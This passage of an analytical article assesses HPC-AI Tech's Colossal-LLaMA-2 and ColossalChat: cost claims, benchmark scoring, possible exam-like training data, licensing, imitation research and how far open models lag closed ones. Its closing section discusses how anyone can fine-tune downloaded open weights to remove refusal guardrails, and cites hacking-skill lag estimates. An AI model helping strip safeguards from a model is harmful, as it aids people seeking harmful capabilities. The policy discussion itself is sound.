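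| Meta's pretraining, in A100-hours | 184,320 | 368,640 |

At $1.15 an hour, the 7B run would have cost about $900, which is high for "a few hundred" but doesn't contradict it. The company's chief technology officer put the cost at several thousand yuan in a set of slides, and 5,000 yuan was then worth about $700. The claim is believable if it covers only GPU time and the GPUs cost around a dollar an hour. HPC-AI Tech did not publish the price it used. Since it rents out GPUs, it may have counted its own costs instead of what a customer would pay. The press release, PR Newswire's *One half-day of training using a few hundred dollars yields similar results* (2023), also offers vouchers for the company's cloud platform.

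Another team might need much more computing time. ChatFlow started from the same 7B model and had about 8 billion tokens of data, but its training took two weeks on 16 A100s, or 5,376 GPU-hours. Some of the difference may come from training on the data more than once.

The bill's largest omission is Meta's pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, 235 times as many as HPC-AI Tech used for the 7B model. At $1.15 an hour, Meta's run for that model would have cost about $212,000. That is a fairer comparison than the "50 million dollars" the company mentions as the popular estimate for pretraining a large model from scratch. The bill also appears to leave out data collection and cleaning, the experiments on vocabulary size, failed runs and salaries.

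### Benchmark scores

HPC-AI Tech tested the models with its own open-source software, ColossalEval. MMLU is a set of English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and CMMLU and C-Eval are Chinese counterparts. AGIEval draws on standardized tests in both languages, and GAOKAO on Chinese college entrance exams. These are some of the results on the Colossal-AI project page, with the models' official scores in brackets where the page gives them:

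| Model | MMLU | CMMLU | AGIEval | GAOKAO | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 44.47 (45.30) | 32.97 | 32.60 | 25.46 | – |
| Atom-7B (from LLaMA-2) | 49.96 | 41.10 | 39.83 | 33.00 | – |
| **Colossal-LLaMA-2-7B** | 53.06 | 49.89 | 51.48 | 58.82 | 50.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 46.97 (54.16) | 57.67 (57.07) | 45.76 | 52.60 | 54.0 |
| InternLM-7B | 46.70 (51.00) | 52.00 | 44.77 | 61.64 | 52.8 |
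| Qwen-7B | 54.29 (56.70) | 56.03 (58.80) | 52.47 | 56.42 | 59.6 |
| **Colossal-LLaMA-2-13B** | 56.42 | 61.80 | 54.69 | 69.53 | 60.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 54.84 (59.17) | 62.62 (61.97) | 52.08 | 58.25 | 58.1 |

Colossal-LLaMA-2-7B improved on LLaMA-2 in both languages and beat every other Chinese model in the comparison that started from LLaMA-2-7B. Its results were mixed against Baichuan2, InternLM and Qwen, which Chinese companies and laboratories pretrained from scratch on 1.6 to 2.6 trillion tokens. It trailed Qwen-7B on every benchmark except GAOKAO, and trailed the 7B versions of all three on CMMLU and C-Eval. The C-Eval scores come from that benchmark's official leaderboard, so they depend least on HPC-AI Tech's software.

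The choice of evaluation software can change the ranking. Baichuan2-7B scored 46.97 on MMLU in ColossalEval, six points below Colossal-LLaMA-2-7B, but its official score of 54.16 would put it a point ahead. The 13B models show the same reversal. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes testing with in-house software that incorporates two public evaluation frameworks, so neither score comes from a neutral party.

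Such gaps can arise from how the software scores a model's answers. It can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D or require the model to write out the right letter. If a model puts most probability on the right letter but begins its reply with a sentence, the first method would mark it correct and the second might not. ColossalEval supports several methods. Most of its CMMLU scores for the Baichuan models are slightly above the official ones, so it doesn't give competitors lower scores in every case.

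### Did the models practise for the exams?

The 33-point rise on GAOKAO is hard to explain by better Chinese alone. LLaMA-2 scored 25.46, about what guessing would earn on four-option questions. After retraining on only 8.5 billion tokens, the model outscored Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B on this test but stayed well behind both on CMMLU, which also tests Chinese knowledge. Similarly, the 13B model beat Baichuan2-13B by 11 points on GAOKAO but scored slightly lower on CMMLU.

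Ordinary Chinese text does not usually have this effect. Zhao and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's scores on C-Eval, GAOKAO and AGIEval stayed about the same after further training on 30 billion or 100 billion tokens. ChatFlow, trained on about as much data as Colossal-LLaMA-2-7B, scored 40.7 on GAOKAO and 40.2 on CMMLU, although its developers used a different test set-up. Its training data were public and included instructions as well as ordinary text.

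Text that resembles exam questions can raise scores much faster. Gan and colleagues' model improved more from a much smaller set with many questions and answers, including multiple-choice ones, than from the 650 billion tokens of ordinary text it was trained on first. Chen and colleagues chose web topics to match the subjects in MMLU and CMMLU and added synthetic science questions with answers. Their model's score on Chinese entrance-exam biology rose from 43.81 to 69.52. Based on trials with a smaller model, they attributed part of the benefit of synthetic data to its similarity in format to the tests.

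HPC-AI Tech most likely benefited from something similar, since it describes selecting high-quality "knowledge" data. This would also help explain why the 7B model's English score rose by nearly nine points when the aim was to keep it from falling. Such practice is legitimate and may teach real knowledge, but it makes exam scores less predictive of how the model performs on other tasks. For instance, none of the five benchmarks in the table tests programming, and Chen and colleagues saw Llama-3's coding ability drop sharply in early trials of continual pretraining.

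The same doubt applies to the 13B model's gain in mathematics. It scored 58.83 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 31.31 for LLaMA-2. HPC-AI Tech added data for particular tasks to this version, including summarization, information extraction and "complex problem-solving chains", but it names no mathematics dataset. Gan and colleagues added 0.1 billion tokens of rewritten mathematics problems in their last training stage and saw a large gain on GSM8K, but they warned that their model might only have learned the format of the problems. Their model scored 68.46, so HPC-AI Tech's claim to outperform "all other 13B models" on GSM8K holds only for the models it compared.

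Contamination, where the training data includes the test questions themselves, would be more serious. Neither announcement describes a check for it. Because the weights are public, outsiders could look for signs of it without the training data, for example by testing the models on Gaokao papers from 2024 onwards, which are newer than both models. A sharp drop in scores on those papers would suggest that the models had seen the older questions.

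### Licence, data and safety

HPC-AI Tech released the models "without any commercial restrictions" and promised "complete transparency" about the training process, code and weights, but not about the data. The company's *Colossal-LLaMA-2* collection on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, contains the two models and no dataset. The company therefore seems to have kept its corpus private, so others can retest the models but cannot repeat the training. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, released all 100 billion tokens they used.

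The licence claim is also too broad. Meta's licence for LLaMA-2, unlike LLaMA's, allows commercial use, but with conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when LLaMA-2 came out needs Meta's permission. Nobody may use the model or its outputs to improve a language model outside the LLaMA-2 family. HPC-AI Tech could not lift these conditions, even if it added none of its own, though they make little difference to most businesses.

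HPC-AI Tech devotes one paragraph of its 13B announcement to safety. It lists "enhancements" on political and religious sensitivity, abusive language, hatred, bias, illegal activities, physical harm, mental health, privacy, and ethics, so that the model "adheres to correct values". It doesn't explain whether it added examples of good answers or removed bad text. Gan and colleagues, for example, wrote more than 30 filtering rules, some aimed at toxic text. HPC-AI Tech also doesn't define "correct values", give the amount of safety data, or report a safety test. Even well-chosen data would offer limited protection, because a base model hasn't been trained to know when to refuse. Anyone building a chatbot on the 13B model would have to add that training and test the result.

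## Does cheap open replication narrow the gap with closed laboratories?

In early 2025 Yang You said that a partnership with the chip maker Huawei was meant to let "more people make and deploy their own models", according to cnyes, a Taiwanese financial news site. That is an argument for wider access, but Yang You does not seem to have publicly predicted that open models would catch up with closed ones.

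Also in early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.58 million for training a leading open-weight model drew an objection from Yang You. According to unwire.hk (2025), Yang You said that this paid for a single experiment and that developing such a model might take dozens. Yang You deleted the post and apologised after an online backlash. The objection was sound, because DeepSeek's paper, as quoted by the newsletter Geopolitechs, excludes "preliminary research" and test runs from the total. It also applies to HPC-AI Tech's figure of a "few hundred dollars" for Colossal-LLaMA-2.

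The case for open replication comes mainly from HPC-AI Tech's own announcements. When the company launched ColossalChat in March 2023, it asked on Synced how outsiders could join in while OpenAI kept its models closed, cut their costs, and keep their data from leaking through another company's API. HPC-AI Tech sold computing time and training services, so it had a commercial interest in the answers. The notes to an early podcast interview with Yang You, Metacast's *Professor Building The Nextgen AI Infrastructure*, list open source as the company's "go-to-market strategy".

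The argument that cheap open replication narrows the gap combines three claims: outsiders can reproduce the training method, they can match a closed model's quality on a small budget, and repeated replication keeps open models close to the frontier. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other two.

### Reproducing the method

HPC-AI Tech and Microsoft each published working code for every stage of RLHF in 2023, but getting a better chatbot out of such code is harder. Zheng, Dou and colleagues from Fudan University and ByteDance reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) that PPO often failed and was sensitive to its settings. More than three months after ColossalChat's release, they still complained of an "absence of open-source implementations".

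"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" compared many versions of PPO and found that limits on how far training could move the model mattered most. It also found reward an unreliable way to judge a run, and instead tracked the length of the chatbot's answers, its perplexity and its distance from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

The quality of the reward model limited the quality of the chatbot. This is a problem for ColossalChat because its reward model probably learned from English rankings of other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues released separate reward models for Chinese and English, which ColossalChat's users would otherwise have had to train themselves.

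### Matching quality on a small budget

ColossalChat's SFT stage was imitation, and a Berkeley group tested the limits of that approach. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of requests. They used nearly 90,000 examples, a similar number to ColossalChat's 104,000 pairs, though many of theirs were whole conversations.

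About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, broad imitation brought no improvement, and more imitation data didn't help. Larger base models did. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

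| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The model in the last row was trained on only about 6,000 examples, yet it closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT. Imitation can therefore teach a narrow skill with little data. Matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take far more data on far more subjects.

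The raters missed the difference because the models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model trained on the most imitation data also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA. One imitation model, when asked how actor-critic methods improve on an older algorithm, gave a tidy, confident list that was completely wrong. The researchers had also left out programming and non-English prompts, which crowd workers could not judge reliably.

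GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same trends as the human raters. This weakens HPC-AI Tech's evidence, which consisted of sample answers and a GPT-4 comparison with Alpaca, because both reveal a change in style better than a gap in knowledge.

ColossalChat adds RLHF, which Gudibande and colleagues did not test but said might improve the results. Zheng and colleagues found that their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models lost to ChatGPT less often after RLHF than after SFT alone, and described the result as "comparable alignment performance". By alignment they mean being helpful, honest and harmless, which is different from knowing as much as ChatGPT. RLHF can teach a model to use its knowledge better or to refuse a request, but it's hard to see how rewarding good answers would supply facts that LLaMA never learned. If the people ranking answers are swayed by a confident tone, RLHF may even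 reinforce confident wrong answers.

Gudibande and colleagues' criticism of imitation applies less to Colossal-LLaMA-2, because continual pretraining changes the base model, which is where they thought open developers should put their effort. Its training used 8.5 billion tokens, 57 times as many as their largest imitation set but still a small fraction of Meta's pretraining data. The model's exam scores rose, which shows that low-cost retraining can improve an open model. But HPC-AI Tech compared those scores only with those of other open models, so they don't measure the gap with ChatGPT.

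### Keeping up with the frontier

Several groups measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in scores in May was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A one-month difference between two averages is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

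Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, records when a closed model first passed a given score and when an open one followed. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Models are less likely to have been trained on private benchmarks or tuned for them, so those results are probably the better guide to new tasks. The method measures a lag only after an open model has caught up, so it can miss the closed laboratories' latest advances.

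Britain's AI safety institute found that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in hacking skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result, and also a result for a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture.

| What was measured | Source | Published | Open models' lag |
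|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | – | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | – | 8–10 months |
| Hacking skills | Semafor, on the British institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
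| Hacking skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Open models have therefore stayed fairly close to the frontier. A steady lag means they are improving about as fast as closed models, not catching up. But they can become much more useful even if the lag doesn't shrink. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025, whereas the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that built Anthropic's business.

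The leading open models come from developers that pretrain at scale, so cheap replication doesn't explain this progress. Tunguz (2026), an investor, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. Ant Group's laboratory has trained a one-trillion-parameter model, according to Interconnects. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model so far, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the Chinese state newspaper's People's Daily Online. Kimi K3 is 400 times the size of Coati-7B. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill 70 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

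Low-cost methods still matter once a developer has a strong base model. DeepSeek spent about $300,000 turning its V3 model into R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That is about 5% of the $5.58 million for V3's final training run. R1, like Colossal-LLaMA-2, was therefore cheap only if the cost of pretraining the base model is excluded, but DeepSeek had paid that cost itself.

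How much these developers owe to imitation is disputed. DeepSeek says R1's success did not depend on copying rivals' outputs. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* (2026) attributes the progress of leading Chinese developers to "ingenuity and imitation". Both accounts fit the Berkeley results, since Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work well between groups with equally good base models. Their negative result concerned a weak model copying a much stronger one, which was ColossalChat's position in 2023.

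### HPC-AI Tech's work after 2023

HPC-AI Tech then turned to video with Open-Sora, a project to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's video generator, Sora. In a set of slides, the company promised to keep the training cost within $10,000. It planned to pretrain on images, then pretrain on video, and finally fine-tune on high-quality clips. For the image phase it used PixArt-α, an existing model it credits to Huawei, much as ColossalChat had started from LLaMA.

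In September 2024, HPC-AI Tech (2024) announced a $50 million funding round for a video model and a GPU platform. The sum suggests that a competitive product cost much more to build than the advertised training run. In early 2025, the company published a guide to fine-tuning DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and began selling access to R1 on Huawei chips.

That service lasted about a month. On 1 March 2025 the company, which trades in China as Luchen Technology, said it would close the service within a week, making it the first firm to drop the DeepSeek API, according to TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025). Insiders blamed the cost. TMTPost's *Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek* reported that Yang You had warned in February that selling access to models might be China's least profitable AI business in the short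 term.

Yang You estimated, according to unwire.hk, that producing 100 billion tokens a day would earn 48 million yuan a month but need about 4,000 machines costing 450 million. DeepSeek then reported running costs of $87,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour, which works out to about 1,800 GPUs, or some 230 machines if each holds eight. DeepSeek said it would earn $562,000 a day from them at R1's full prices, more than twice the daily income in Yang You's example.

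The two calculations may not cover the same mix of traffic. Yang You also objected that DeepSeek's own app and website kept its machines busy, whereas a reliable service for other businesses needs five times as much computing power in reserve. That explains only part of the 17-fold difference in the number of machines, and DeepSeek was probably also much better at running its own model. Outside providers struggled to match DeepSeek's costs even though it had published many of the software components, so having the open weights did not make them as efficient as DeepSeek.

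By 2026 HPC-AI Tech's website offered access to Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, alongside GPUs and fine-tuning. The company now seems to see itself mainly as a supplier of computing and tools for models pretrained by others. This fits Yang You's remarks about access better than it fits a plan to rival the closed laboratories.

### The dispute over open weights

The main safety objection to open weights is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its guardrails. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so it cannot block a dangerous user or correct a fault for everyone at once, as a closed developer can. Cheap training tools add to the concern by letting more people remove guardrails. The methods used to teach a model Chinese or a company's vocabulary can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

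The risk depends mostly on how capable the model is. Coati-7B's training data had no examples of refusals, but the model was too weak at reasoning to help an attacker much. The same tools are more worrying when the model is good at hacking. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders have about that long after a closed model first shows a dangerous skill before an unrestricted copy is available to anyone with enough GPUs.

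Replication can also spread safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text as they imitated more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned from it to decline some requests. This helps developers who want a safe chatbot but can't afford to write their own training examples, though it doesn't stop anyone who wants to build an unsafe one.

One reply to the objection is that openness has benefits. Organisations can adapt an open model and run it without sending confidential data to its developer. Researchers can examine and retrain it, and Zheng and colleagues argued that the shortage of open code was holding back work on alignment itself. In remarks translated by ChinaTalk, the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan replies instead that people intent on harm will find a way whether models are open or closed. This is a weaker reply, because making something cheaper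 and easier usually increases the number of people who try it.

Price and power matter too. In July 2026, Tunguz put the price of the typical leading open model about 15% below GPT-5.2's, and that of the cheapest about 90% below. Nearly 200 American start-ups opposed limits on their use of Chinese open models, according to *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) in People's Daily Online, which has an obvious interest in the story. Tiezhen Wang told AI Proem that open models check the power of a few closed laboratories.

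That check is limited because few people can run a model with trillions of parameters, even if it is open. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026), a commentary against banning open models, concedes that most users would rather not host one. They rent access from companies that can compete on price and refuse suspicious customers. These companies have no control over a well-funded group that runs its own copy.

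The length of the lag also affects proposals to slow AI development. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) describes Chinese companies continuing to develop open tools while American executives warn that a slowdown may be necessary. If only the closed laboratories slowed down, open developers could reach the present frontier within months, and the slowdown would do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Including open developers in the slowdown would avoid this, but it would delay the cheaper and more adaptable models that their users want.
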